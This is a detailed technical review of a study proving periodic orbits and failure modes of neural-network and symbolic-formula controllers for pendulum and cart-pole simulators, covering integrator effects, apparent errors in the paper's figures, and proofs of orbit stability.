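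They also tested both integrators at h = 0.025, and there the printed returns need care. The deep network's mean under semi-implicit Euler goes from −149 to −298, exactly double. Twice as many steps would give this result without any loss of control, so the episodes probably still lasted ten simulated seconds. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) multiplies each reward by the time that has passed since the last step, which removes the effect. Halving the returns at h = 0.025 does the same:

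| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 (training) | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025, halved | Explicit, 0.025, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, k = 9, gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |
| Formula, k = 9, CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |

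Cyranka and colleagues write that the performance of the Landajuela controller changes dramatically when the step size is halved. Under semi-implicit Euler, performance hardly changes after adjusting for the number of steps. The large losses all occur under explicit Euler, and even there the ten-neuron network recovers when the steps are smaller.

The mean of −703 probably averages two very different outcomes. The worst motion the search found under explicit Euler scored −5,391 in 1,000 steps, or about −1,078 per normal episode. If 60 percent of starts led to this motion and the rest scored −150, the mean would be −707 and the standard deviation about 460, close to the reported −703 and 445.

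### A rod that spins forever

Theorem 2 of the study establishes that, under the Landajuela controller, the pendulum has a periodic orbit that stays away from the upright resting state. The theorem covers explicit Euler with step sizes h = 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001, and semi-implicit Euler with all of these except h = 0.05. On each orbit, the rod goes counter-clockwise over the top once per period.

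An energy calculation shows why a controller built to swing the rod up might also keep it spinning. In continuous time, the energy ½ω² + 15 cos θ changes at the rate 3uω, so over one full turn it changes by three times the integral of the torque u over the angle. A fast rod gets full torque in its direction of motion during most of the lower half-turn, which adds at most 6π, or about 18.8. During the upper half-turn, the controller brakes and removes up to the same amount. If the gain and loss cancel, the rod returns to the top with the speed it had one turn earlier and goes round again.

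According to the theorem, each episode on these orbits lowers the reward by at least 0.198, but this figure is a bound for a single step, since it comes from the best reward at any point of the cycle. A loss of at least 0.198 per step is enough to show that the return goes to minus infinity as the episode gets longer. The actual loss can be much larger, averaging about 5.4 per step for the worst motion under explicit Euler.

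The theorem does not cover the training simulator, where every rod settled upright in 100 simulations from rest. It also does not cover semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.025, although a figure's caption describes the orbits simulated at that setting as proven by the theorems to continue forever. The simulations in the figure last six seconds. The worst motion the search found at this setting scored −1,668 in 1,000 steps, a much smaller penalty than an endless spin would probably incur. A rod that spins for several seconds and then settles would explain both the figure and the score.

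### What the durations suggest

Cyranka and colleagues list the number of steps in each orbit of the Landajuela controller. Multiplying it by the step size gives the duration of one turn in seconds:

| Step size | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 steps, 1.400 s | no proof |
| 0.025 | 55 steps, 1.375 s | no proof |
| 0.01 | 166 steps, 1.660 s | 202 steps, 2.020 s |
| 0.005 | 358 steps, 1.790 s | 398 steps, 1.990 s |
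| 0.0025 | 721 steps, 1.803 s | 760 steps, 1.900 s |
| 0.001 | 1,839 steps, 1.839 s | 1,870 steps, 1.870 s |

As the step size shrinks, the durations approach about 1.85 seconds, from below under explicit Euler and from above under semi-implicit Euler. The gap between their durations falls from 0.36 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 seconds, roughly in proportion to the step size. This is expected when two first-order methods approximate the same true motion.

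This suggests that the pendulum in continuous time has a spinning orbit under this controller, which did not appear in the training simulator because its steps were too coarse. If so, explicit Euler shows at a large step size a real failure that semi-implicit Euler shows only at small ones. With semi-implicit Euler, the orbit takes longer as the step size grows, presumably because the rod crosses the top more slowly, until at some step size it no longer gets across and the controller catches it.

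All this is inferred from ten proofs about ten different maps, and none of the proofs covers continuous time. The proved orbit at h = 0.05 also reaches the simulator's speed limit. A real rod has no such limit, so the inference applies to the equations with the speed limit included.

### Orbits of the ten fitted formulas

One might blame the Landajuela formula's trouble on its division by cos θ. The formulas with k = 9 show that this is not the whole explanation. The one tuned by gradient descent is

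u = −((1.30ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ)/0.52,

which divides only by a constant. Theorem 3 proves that it has persistent orbits under semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, and under explicit Euler with h = 0.025 and 0.0125. This includes the exact simulator in which the formula was tuned. Theorem 4 proves orbits for the version tuned by CMA-ES, but only under explicit Euler, with h = 0.05 and 0.0125.

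For the gradient-tuned formula, the turn durations under the two integrators again get closer as the time step h shrinks. At h = 0.05, a turn takes 1.25 seconds under explicit Euler and 1.75 to 1.90 seconds under semi-implicit Euler. At h = 0.0125, it takes about 1.48 and 1.75 seconds, respectively.

The appendix to the study lists 109 orbits for the ten formulas, or 119 including those of the Landajuela controller. Only five of them occur in the training simulator, all from the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9. For just over half of the 109, the step size is only close to the listed one. Theorem 4 skips h = 0.025 because none of the five orbits listed for the CMA-ES formula at that setting has exactly that step size.

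Some of the entries describe the same orbit in mirror image. All ten formulas are odd, so reversing both the angle and the speed reverses the torque. Every clockwise orbit therefore has a counter-clockwise mirror image, and a proof of one also proves the other. In the list, an angle θ often reappears as 6π − θ, which is the same position as −θ. For instance, one formula with k = 7 has an orbit that starts at angle 6.05378 with speed 4.24904 and another that starts at angle 12.79578 with speed −4.24904, and the two angles add up to 6π.

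Other entries start at different points of one cycle. Under explicit Euler with h = 0.025, the CMA-ES formula with k = 7 has one listed orbit through angle 4.42014 and speed 7.56331, and another through 14.24033 and −7.35421. One step from the first state leads to

angle 4.42014 + 0.025 × 7.56331 = 4.60922

speed 7.56331 + 0.025 × (15 sin 4.42014 + 6) = 7.35421

The mirror image of this state has angle 6π − 4.60922 = 14.24034 and speed −7.35421, which is the other entry up to rounding.

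A cycle's best single-step reward is the same wherever one starts, and its mirror image has the same best reward. Merging each formula's entries that have the same integrator, step size, period and best reward (to five decimals) reduces the 109 entries to 93. The rod spins over the top in all of them, and many differ only in where the individual steps fall along nearly the same path, so there are fewer than 93 kinds of failure.

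The orbits in the training simulator also bear on the suggestion that mean return is unrelated to harmful cycles. The gradient-tuned formula with k = 9 had the lowest mean return in training conditions, −207, and the largest spread. Its low mean was a weak sign of a harmful cycle. The Landajuela controller's mean return of −150 was not a sign of one, since it was indistinguishable from the deep network's.

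### Rods that hang instead of spinning

Some of the worst motions in the study are not spins at all. The gradient-tuned formula with k = 7 is

u = −(1.074ω cos θ + 3.064 sin θ)/0.482.

For a rod at rest at θ = 2.73, the formula gives −2.54, which the simulator clips to −2. The rod is stuck there, as it was under the made-up policy, but this formula comes from a trained network. Cyranka and colleagues proved that in the training simulator, a rod that starts near this position swings around it for at least 1,000 steps (50 seconds), with a return of −7,483. The CMA-ES formula with k = 7 has the same defect.

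The rod stays trapped if the torque remains at its limit throughout the swing. Under the gradient-tuned formula, the largest such swing reaches about 0.057 radians to either side, with a top speed of 0.21, according to a linear estimate. The states inside these swings, around 2.73 and −2.73 radians together, make up about 0.6 percent of the benchmark's possible starting states, so a test of 100 random episodes would miss all of them more than half the time.

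The same arithmetic applies to searches that rely on sampling. Nasir and Zenati tested a policy for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to leave a valley. They found no traps and took this to mean that there were no significant ones at all. A search with few starting points could easily miss a trap the size of the pendulum's.

The most extreme score among the examples in the pendulum study is −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, for a formula with k = 9 in the training simulator. This is −1,000π², the return of a rod that hangs straight down with the motor off. An odd formula always gives zero torque there, because π and −π are the same position, so the torque must equal its own negative. However, the slightest push is enough for the controller to begin swinging the rod up. Many of the listed persistent solutions for the longer formulas begin extremely close to this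 position. From one such start, the gradient-tuned formula with k = 19 takes 13.9 seconds to bring the rod to the top. These solutions show long delays, so they are weak evidence of lasting traps.

Other slow recoveries begin near the speed limit of 8. From one such start, the gradient-tuned formula with k = 7 took 15.65 seconds to recover in the training simulator. A benchmark episode would not start there and would be too short to show the recovery.

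### Are simpler controllers less robust?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that the simpler controllers are less robust, contrary to the common hope that short formulas carry over better to new conditions. They contradict this in the introduction, where they say robustness is inversely proportional to the number of parameters. In the results they say it is proportional to complexity, which fits their data. Switching between the two integrators at h = 0.05 changed the return from the same starting state by an average of 18 for the deep network, 188 for the ten-neuron network and 479 to 577 for the three formulas.

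The search ranks the controllers in the same order in most cases. Over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, the worst motion it found scored −426 for the deep network, −874 for the Landajuela controller and −927 for the small network. Under explicit Euler, the Landajuela controller did far worse, with −5,391 against −747 for the small network and −401 for the deep one. Cyranka and colleagues found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on the pendulum and list no proved pendulum orbit for either network, but they did not prove that none exists.

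The study uses only one deep network and one small network to represent all networks of their kind, and it gives mean returns for only three of the eleven formulas. A second training run could produce a deep network that behaves differently. The formulas also differ from the networks in more than size. Cyranka and colleagues tuned the formulas' constants for the highest return in one simulator, which may have fitted them to its quirks. Tuning the same formulas on several integrators and step sizes at once would show how much of the loss comes from their form and how much from tuning them in one simulator.

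An uncontrolled difference of this kind biased earlier comparisons in the opposite direction. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reran experiments in which short programs had coped with new conditions and neural networks had failed. In a car-racing simulator, the original networks drove much faster than the programs and crashed on every unfamiliar track. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave speed less weight in the reward, 13 of 30 new networks learned the first training track. Of these, about three quarters finished one unfamiliar track and 69 percent finished another. Only 4 of the 15 networks trained on a second track learned it, but all four finished both unfamiliar tracks.

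The controller's observations also mattered. In a grid world, a network that saw the whole grid failed almost completely when the grid grew to 100 × 100. A simpler network given the same limited observations as the programs got the maximum score on four of the five tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that much of the programs' apparent advantage came from the reward and the observations. The pendulum study has not ruled out a similar explanation for the apparent advantage of deep networks.

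Depth does not protect controllers in general, either. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies trained deep policies on continuous control tasks using Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby motions separate. It addresses deep policies that produce chaotic motion, where a small change in the state can substantially reduce the total reward. The pendulum results are therefore best read as applying to the particular controllers in that experiment. Controller size is a plausible but untested explanation for them.

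### Could an adversary use the orbits?

Cyranka and colleagues also say they prove "the adversarial exploitability of a wide class of controllers". Their attacker knows the harmful orbits, has access to the simulation setup, and reconfigures the system so that it drifts towards one of them. The theorems establish that the orbits exist, but the study does not carry out an attack, model an attacker with limited resources, or measure how large a disturbance an attack would need.

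For most of the listed orbits, an attacker would have to change the integrator or the step size. Someone with that much control over the simulator could spoil the result more simply, for example by altering the torque directly. The two formulas with k = 7 and the gradient-tuned one with k = 9 are more worrying because they fail in the unmodified training simulator. Against a k = 7 formula, the attacker would only have to leave the rod almost still at 24 degrees from the bottom. To exploit a spinning orbit, the attacker would have to bring the rod into the orbit's region of attraction, which the study does not compute.

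No later work appears to have repeated the pendulum study or disputed its results, although the code is public. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows closed loops in the behaviour of trained recurrent policies, which are much larger systems and carry a memory from step to step. The loops appear in eight video-game environments, with three network designs and two training methods, and accompany successful play. The evidence consists of plotted trajectories, which cannot distinguish a true cycle from a slow drift. Proving such a cycle with the contraction test would require including the network's memory in the state and writing the game as a differentiable map.

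## A proved balancing orbit: the cart-pole

For their second system, a pole hinged to a cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved four periodic orbits of their deep network, but they proved none for the pendulum. They base their claim to the first such proof for a deep network on these four orbits. In all four, the pole stays within about 3.5 degrees of upright, as the task requires. When they simulated the same network with smaller steps, their search also found a motion that fails badly at the task.

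### Swinging up a pole from a cart

The cart runs along a track, and the pole starts hanging down. The motor pushes only the cart, so the policy has to swing the pole up by moving the cart back and forth, and then balance it. Researchers have used this task for years. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) uses the same masses and friction but a shorter pole. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), deep ReLU networks set the motor voltage for both the swing-up and the balancing.

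The state consists of the cart's position x and speed x′ and the pole's angle θ and angular speed θ′. The cart and the pole each have mass 0.5, the pole is 0.6 long, and the motor pushes with a force of up to 10 in either direction. The training simulator uses explicit Euler with h = 0.01, whereas the pendulum's uses the semi-implicit rule. The reward at each step is cos θ, which is 1 for an upright pole and −1 for a hanging one. An episode lasts 500 steps, or five seconds, and ends early if the cart strays more than 2.4 from the middle of the track.

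Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, then fitted several formulas and a 25-neuron network to imitate it. The table gives mean returns over 100 episodes, with those at the smaller step size halved, as they were for the pendulum.

| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005, halved | Semi-implicit, 0.005, halved |
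|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, k = 21 | 334 | 220 | 316 | 237 |
| 25-neuron network | 333 | 273 | 342 | 293 |
| Deep network | 383 | 381 | 382 | 380 |

The deep network's reward falls 117 short of the possible 500. A swing-up lasting a little over a second would account for that, since the reward averages about zero while the pole travels from bottom to top. The network's results hardly depend on the simulator, and judged by reward it is an excellent controller in all four settings.

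### Four cycles near upright

Theorem 6 of the study establishes these periodic orbits for the deep network:

| Integrator | Step size | States in the cycle | Duration | Largest angle from upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.009808 | 74 | 0.73 s | 0.061 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.009821 | 69 | 0.68 s | 0.052 |
| Explicit | 0.004972 | 141 | 0.70 s | 0.058 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.004909 | 138 | 0.68 s | 0.053 |

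The pole rocks from side to side about one and a half times a second, and its tip never moves more than 4 centimetres from the vertical line through the hinge. The reward is at least 0.998 at every step, so this orbit counts as successful balancing.

Under the theorem, these orbits still count as persistent, as does a pendulum that spins forever. The set distance from the target, ε, is only about 0.04, and the wobble qualifies because the pole and cart never come to rest together in the upright position. Judging whether a persistent orbit is harmful requires knowing ε and the size of the motion.

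Cyranka and colleagues measure a state's distance from the target as the largest of |x′|, |θ| and |θ′|, which leaves out the cart's position. An upright pole at rest therefore counts as on target wherever the cart is, even beyond the end of the track. The data listed for the four orbits also omit the cart's position, so they do not show how much of the track the wobble uses or where it takes place.

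All four proofs left the step size h free, so the first orbit is proved for a simulator with h = 0.009808, not for the training simulator's h = 0.01. Theorem 6's wording, "h close to 0.005 and h = 0.01 (native)", could be misread as covering the training simulator. At exactly 0.01, a wobble of 0.726 seconds would last 72.6 steps, which is not a whole number, so the orbit might close only after several wobbles, or never. The pole would very probably still balance, but the theorem does not cover that case.

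The table corrects two step sizes that the appendix to the extended version prints as 0.0004972 and 0.0004909, a tenth of the values above. According to a footnote to the theorem, the true step sizes are at most 2 percent below the nominal 0.005, but the printed values are 90 percent below it. They would also make the wobble last 0.07 seconds instead of 0.7. The conference version by Cyranka and colleagues omits the appendix but keeps the footnote, so the printed values almost certainly contain an extra zero.

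The printed equations of motion appear to contain another error, because they add the pole's mass to its length when they should multiply the two. With the sum, a denominator in the pole's equation becomes 2.4 − 3.3 = −0.9 when the pole points straight up, and gravity would push a leaning pole back upright. With the product, the denominator is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, and the pole falls over as it should. An orbit theorem holds for the map in the code, so anyone reusing it should check the code rather than the printed formula.

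### The worst runs

For the cart-pole, the search for bad motions could not simply minimise the return. A controller can hold the pole up while the cart runs away, and the reward cos θ would stay near 1. Cyranka and colleagues therefore gave each step the penalty

−cos θ + ½(θ′)² + ½(x′)²

and switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track. A motionless upright pole has a penalty of −1 per step, and the four proved orbits average between −0.89 and −0.91.

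The formula with k = 21 shows why this was necessary. It is

u = −(6.76 sin θ + 3.62θ′)/(0.75(3.25 sin θ + 0.66θ′)(9.13 sin θ + 1.20θ′) + 0.14),

where u is the motor command before clipping to between −1 and 1. Neither the position nor the speed of the cart appears in it, so nothing in the formula can bring a drifting cart back. In one run under semi-implicit Euler, the pole settles about 0.01 radians from upright while the cart moves off faster and faster.

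These are the largest penalties the search found over 2,000 steps:

| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005 | Semi-implicit, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, k = 21 | 29,878 | 41,447 | 8,694 | 11,204 |
| 25-neuron network | 521 | 2,684,697 | 2,344 | 798,442 |
| Deep network | −227 | −307 | 1,182 | 396,075 |

The study prints these totals with the opposite sign and labels them sums of rewards. That label cannot be right, because 2,000 rewards of at least −1 each add up to at least −2,000.

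The alarming entry is the deep network's last, a total of 396,075 in only ten simulated seconds. That is about 198 per step, nearly all of it from the speed terms. A cart moving at 20 metres per second or a pole spinning three times a second would produce that much. In the same simulator the network had a mean return of 761 with a standard deviation of 18, so nothing like this showed up in the 100 test episodes. With a step size less than 2 percent smaller, the same network has a proved orbit in which the pole balances forever.

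The total includes anything that happened after the cart left the track, if it did. On a real track, the cart would hit the end stop long before covering the distance these speeds imply. The total is therefore a poor measure of damage, though it clearly shows that the controller lost control.

### Which of these runs have proofs

Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic to enclose 120 runs of the small network and three formulas step by step. In every run, the cart leaves the track within 2,000 steps. They could not do the same for the deep network because the wrapping effect made the intervals too wide. The deep network's harmful behaviour has therefore been shown only in simulation, although its harmless behaviour has been proved.

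The simulation is still valuable, because a program that uses rounded arithmetic is also a fixed rule from one state to the next, and this one produced the run. But there is no proof that the exact map does the same. One could try to prove it by treating all the states of the run as unknowns, as in the orbit proofs, but fixing the first state instead of requiring the last state to lead back to it. That would take 8,000 equations, about twice as many as the largest pendulum proof, and it would still fail if a state landed on a clipping edge or a ReLU kink.

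Theorem 5's penalties for the other controllers are evidently ten times too large. It gives at least 266,000 for the k = 21 formula under explicit Euler with h = 0.01, and at least 377,000 under semi-implicit Euler, but the largest enclosed totals in the appendix are 26,674 and 37,943. The conference version repeats the theorem's figures, but one of its captions gives 37,746 for a run of this formula, and the search found no penalty above 41,447.

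For the small network under explicit Euler, Theorem 5 gives a total of 6,263 at h = 0.01, but the appendix lists that total at h = 0.0025 and gives 519 as the largest value at h = 0.01. The network's worst penalty under semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.005 is 798,442 in the main text but 7.98 million in the appendix. The digits agree, so one figure has a misplaced decimal point, but it is unclear which. None of these errors affects the balancing orbits.

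### What one orbit can refute or support

The claim that the policy always succeeds covers every starting state, so one proved failure refutes it. Engineers call the search for such a failure falsification. *D4+* (2025), which applies falsification to driving manoeuvres, contrasts it with verification, which requires a proof that covers all possible inputs and starting conditions. Finding a counterexample can be hard, but it may still be easier than verification.

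One proved good orbit shows only that the policy can succeed, and Theorem 6 shows this only for balancing, not for the full cart-pole task. It does not show that a pole that starts out hanging ever reaches the balancing orbit. The first cycle consists of 74 points in a four-dimensional space, so a random starting state has no chance of being exactly one of them.

The evidence needed to refute a claim depends on how the claim is worded. A finite run can refute "the cart never leaves the track", and the 120 enclosed runs do so for the small network and the three formulas. "The pole eventually comes to rest upright" has no deadline, so no finite run can refute it. The deep network's wobble is a periodic orbit in which the pole rocks forever, so it refutes this claim for the simulators in which the orbit exists. The same orbit is compatible with "the pole eventually stays within 0.1 radians of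 upright", which is closer to what a user would want.

Cyranka and colleagues proved periodic orbits for the cart-pole only with the network that performs best, and none for the controllers that lose control of the cart. Treating more proved orbits as the sign of a worse controller would therefore rank these controllers backwards.

A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence than a search that finds one. For the small network under semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.01, the appendix lists five bad runs. One has a penalty of 2.68 million, and the other four have penalties between −7 and 1. If the search had missed the starting state of that one run, the network would have looked harmless.

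Random testing in the same simulator seems to have met a similar failure just once. Over 100 episodes the small network's mean penalty was 1,413, with a standard deviation of 9,670. One run of about 97,000 and 99 runs averaging about 440 would give both numbers. Under explicit Euler its mean was only 404, slightly better than the deep network's 426 and far below the 2,257 of the k = 21 formula. (These means are higher than some of the worst totals above, probably because ordinary episodes are shorter. The fast swing-up outweighs the quiet steps that follow, whereas over 2,000 steps a balanced pole brings the total back down.)

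At h = 0.01, the search found no serious failure of the deep network, but one may still exist. In all the starting states listed for the other controllers, each of the four variables is within 0.5 of its value for a cart at rest in mid-track with its pole hanging down. Many of these states are at the edge of that range, which suggests that worse ones lie outside it.

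## Proving that an orbit attracts nearby states

The orbit theorems so far do not show whether a pendulum that starts near a cycle approaches it or drifts away. This matters because no machine starts exactly on a cycle.

### Multipliers

Suppose the first state of a run differs from the orbit's first state by a small vector δ. After one step the difference is about Df(x₀)δ, where Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop map. After a full round of p steps it is about Mδ, where

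M = Df(xₚ₋₁) ··· Df(x₁) Df(x₀).

The eigenvalues of M are the orbit's multipliers. Alonso Mozo and colleagues give the standard test: the orbit attracts nearby states if every multiplier has magnitude below 1, and it is unstable if at least one has magnitude above 1. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

An existence proof needs only that no multiplier equals 1, so multipliers of 0.16, −1.25 and 50 are all acceptable.

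Proving attraction takes little extra work once the existence proof is done. That proof gives a thin enclosure for each state, and the matrices Df over these enclosures already appear as blocks of DG. The program only has to multiply these matrices in interval arithmetic and bound the eigenvalues of the product.

### The same orbit at two settings

The map f(x) = μx(1 − x) shows the difference clearly. Call the two states of its period-2 orbit a and b. Subtracting the equations b = f(a) and a = f(b) gives a + b = (μ + 1)/μ, and adding them gives ab = (μ + 1)/μ². The slope of f is μ(1 − 2x), so the multiplier is

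μ²(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = μ² − 2μ(μ + 1) + 4(μ + 1) = 4 + 2μ − μ².

| | μ = 3.2 | μ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.513 and 0.799 | 3/7 and 6/7 |
| Slopes there | −0.083 and −1.917 | 0.5 and −2.5 |
| Multiplier | 0.16 | −1.25 |
| Two-digit guess | (0.51, 0.79) | (0.43, 0.86) |
| Z2 in the existence proof | 20.7 | 11.0 |
| Proved range of the multiplier | −0.0645 to 0.3145 | −1.33 to −1.14 |

The existence proof succeeds in both columns. At μ = 3.5 the guess gives Y = 0.0043, and a radius of 0.0044 passes the test. The repelling orbit is easier to prove because its multiplier is farther from 1, which makes Z2 smaller.

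The last row shows whether each orbit attracts or repels nearby states. At μ = 3.2, Alonso Mozo and colleagues multiplied the slopes over the two enclosures and got an interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the orbit attracts. The interval is wide because the guess has only two digits. At μ = 3.5 the same calculation gives an interval entirely below −1, which proves that the orbit repels.

A short run at μ = 3.5 confirms this. Two steps take the state from 0.43 to 0.4268. It is now on the other side of 3/7, and its distance from 3/7 has grown from 0.0014 to 0.0018. The deviation keeps growing until the trajectory settles on the map's period-4 orbit, whose multiplier is about −0.03.

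The period-2 orbit stops attracting nearby states at μ = 1 + √6 (about 3.449), where its multiplier reaches −1. The existence proof works below, at and above this value, so it doesn't show that the change has occurred.

Most orbits the method finds are unstable, meaning they repel nearby states. For this map, Alonso Mozo and colleagues proved the existence of 8,906 unstable orbits and 372 stable ones, with periods from 2 to 80. For a predator-prey model, they proved the existence of 820,921 unstable orbits and 143,477 stable ones. An ordinary simulation would show almost none of the unstable orbits.

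They also traced where orbits of the predator-prey model stop attracting. They added to the orbit's equations the condition that the multiplier equals −1, made one of the model's two parameters an unknown, and solved for it over a range of the other. For period-2 orbits, this gave curves in the parameter plane with errors of at most about 10⁻⁴. They call the curves candidates because they did not prove that the multiplier passes through −1 there. In principle, an engineer could find where a harmful orbit begins to attract by doing the same with a simulator's step size or a controller's gain.

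### Bounding eigenvalues in two or more dimensions

M is a single number when there is one state variable, but with more variables the program has to bound the eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries are intervals. Alonso Mozo and colleagues suggest using the Gershgorin circle theorem, which defines a disc in the complex plane for each row of the matrix. The disc is centred on the row's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of the discs, so the orbit attracts nearby states if all the discs lie strictly inside the circle of radius 1 around zero.

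The discs can be too large even for a simple system. Take the made-up pendulum policy u = −10θ − 2ω near the upright position. For small angles the acceleration is about 15θ − 30θ − 6ω = −15θ − 6ω, so one explicit Euler step with h = 0.05 gives

new θ = θ + 0.05ω

new ω = −0.75θ + 0.7ω.

The first disc has centre 1 and radius 0.05, and the second has centre 0.7 and radius 0.75. They extend to 1.05 and 1.45, both past 1, so the test fails. But the eigenvalues are about 0.85 ± 0.12i, with size 0.86, so the upright position does attract nearby states.

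One remedy is to change coordinates. The program computes approximate eigenvectors in ordinary arithmetic and uses them as new axes. They need not be exact, because interval arithmetic accounts for the error in the change of coordinates. In these coordinates the matrix is nearly diagonal, so the discs shrink around 0.85 + 0.12i and 0.85 − 0.12i.

Another remedy is to follow the deviation for longer. If some power Mᵏ has size below 1, every eigenvalue of M does too, since the k-th power of an eigenvalue cannot be larger than the size of Mᵏ. Measuring a matrix by its largest row sum, the pendulum example gives:

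| Power of M | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 0.54 |

The deviation can grow at first, but by the sixteenth step it must have shrunk, and this proves attraction.

A long orbit can make M hard to enclose tightly. For a pendulum orbit with 1,870 states, M is a product of 1,870 interval matrices, and the wrapping effect can widen the result at every multiplication. The existence proof avoids this problem by treating every state as an unknown, and the program can similarly treat the intermediate products as unknowns. Thinner enclosures and more digits also help.

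### The multiplier that always equals 1

In continuous time, if the law of motion does not change with time, every periodic orbit has one multiplier equal to 1, because a small shift along the orbit is the same after a full period. For example, if two identical pendulums follow the same cycle and one is a hundredth of a second ahead, it is still a hundredth of a second ahead one period later.

An attracting cycle draws nearby states onto itself but does not correct their timing. To test for attraction, one places a surface across the cycle and studies the return map, which takes each crossing of the surface to the next. The cycle is a fixed point of this map, and the map has all the cycle's multipliers except the trivial multiplier, 1. For example, in polar coordinates, the system r′ = r(1 − r²), φ′ = 1 has a cycle at r = 1 that takes 2π seconds. A small deviation in r shrinks at rate 2,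 so the cycle's multipliers are 1 and e^(−4π), about 0.0000035.

Castelli and Lessard, in *Rigorous numerics in Floquet theory*, compute the multipliers without following the motion step by step. A small deviation from the cycle obeys a linear equation with periodic coefficients. Gaston Floquet proved in 1883 that the matrix that carries deviations forward in time has the form Q(t)e^(Rt), where Q is periodic and R is constant. The eigenvalues of R determine whether deviations grow or shrink. Castelli and Lessard write Q as a Fourier series, treat its coefficients and R as the unknowns of one large equation, and enclose the solution with the same contraction argument that proves an orbit's existence. Their examples are three-variable systems, including the Lorenz equations.

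With only two state variables, a formula gives the remaining multiplier. For the pendulum in continuous time it is the exponential of

3 ∫ (∂u/∂ω) dt,

taken once round the cycle. The orbit attracts if, on balance, extra speed reduces the torque.

### Are the pendulum orbits "necessarily stable"?

Cyranka and colleagues state, but do not show, that the orbits they prove to exist and the motions their search finds are necessarily stable. Their theorem establishes only existence, and their tables list no multipliers.

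The claim has a reasonable basis, because the search works by simulation and a simulated motion near a strongly repelling orbit soon leaves it. Some of the 100 simulated rods released from rest under the Landajuela controller also ended up spinning when the simulator used explicit Euler. But the proved cycles come from Newton's method, which converges to repelling orbits as readily as to attracting ones.

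Cyranka and colleagues describe the k = 7 motion with a return of −7,527 as following an unstable periodic orbit for a while before settling upright.

The search can even favour repelling states, because it looks for the start with the largest penalty over a fixed number of steps. The clearest case is the rod hanging straight down, the apparent source of the score of −9,869.6. To see whether this state repels, write θ = π + δ in the gradient-tuned formula with k = 9,

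u = −((1.303ω + 4.180 sin θ) cos θ + 0.364 sin θ)/0.519.

For small δ, sin θ is about −δ and cos θ about −1, so the torque is about 2.51ω − 7.35δ. Gravity contributes −15δ to the acceleration and the motor three times its torque, which gives

δ″ = 7.5δ′ − 37δ.

The term 7.5δ′ pushes in the direction of motion. In the training simulator, both multipliers have size 1.17, so the hanging position repels nearby states, and deviations from it grow by about 17 percent per step. The study does not specify which of its two k = 9 formulas produced that score, but under the one tuned by CMA-ES the hanging position also repels nearby states, with deviations growing by about 15 percent per step.

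The search moves toward the hanging position because, under the gradient-tuned formula, starting ten times closer to it delays the swing-up by about 14 steps and adds about 140 to the penalty. The search therefore keeps improving its score by moving closer to a state that no real rod could hold.

It is less clear how the simulated rod stayed there for all 1,000 steps (50 seconds). A deviation of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, should grow into a visible swing within about 12 to 14 seconds. Cyranka and colleagues do not discuss this run, and no enclosed motion in their appendix matches it. The enclosed motions of the CMA-ES formula in the same simulator start within a thousandth of the hanging position, and all reach the top within 11 seconds.

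Under the k = 7 formulas, the rest state at θ = 2.73, around which some rods swing, is at best stable and does not attract nearby states. Near this angle the clipped torque does not respond to small changes in the state, so only gravity affects how a small deviation evolves. With semi-implicit Euler and h = 0.05, the multipliers are about 0.98 ± 0.18i. Their product is exactly 1, so each has size exactly 1 and the multiplier test is inconclusive. With explicit Euler their size is 1.017, which proves that the rest state repels nearby states.

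The formula for continuous time suggests that the Landajuela controller's spinning orbit is stable, as claimed. When the torque is below its limit, its slope with respect to speed is −3.12/cos θ. During the lower half-turn the rod moves at roughly 4 to 8 radians per second, which is fast enough to keep the torque at its limit, so the slope is zero. During the upper half-turn cos θ is positive, so the slope is negative wherever the torque is below its limit. The torque jumps where the rod is horizontal, but the jump depends only on the angle and does not affect the multiplier. If the cycle exists in continuous time and the torque falls below its limit anywhere in the upper half-turn, the remaining multiplier is below 1. If the rod reaches the speed limit, the multiplier is 0, because faster and slower rods then continue at the same speed.

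This argument is about the equations of motion, but the theorems concern simulators with finite steps. To determine whether each of the 119 listed pendulum orbits attracts nearby states, someone would have to multiply the two-by-two matrices along the orbit and check the eigenvalues of the product.

### Attracting orbits of a language model

Researchers have also applied computer-assisted proofs to neural networks that are not used for control. Cyranka and colleagues cite an early example, a 2022 study by Kuehn and Queirolo of recurrent networks, which feed their own output back as input.

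Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, proved attracting orbits for a much larger network, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model reads its own output and has no machine to steer, no target and no reward, so it is not a controller. But both the existence proof and the attraction proof work for this network, which has 24 layers and a state of 896 numbers.

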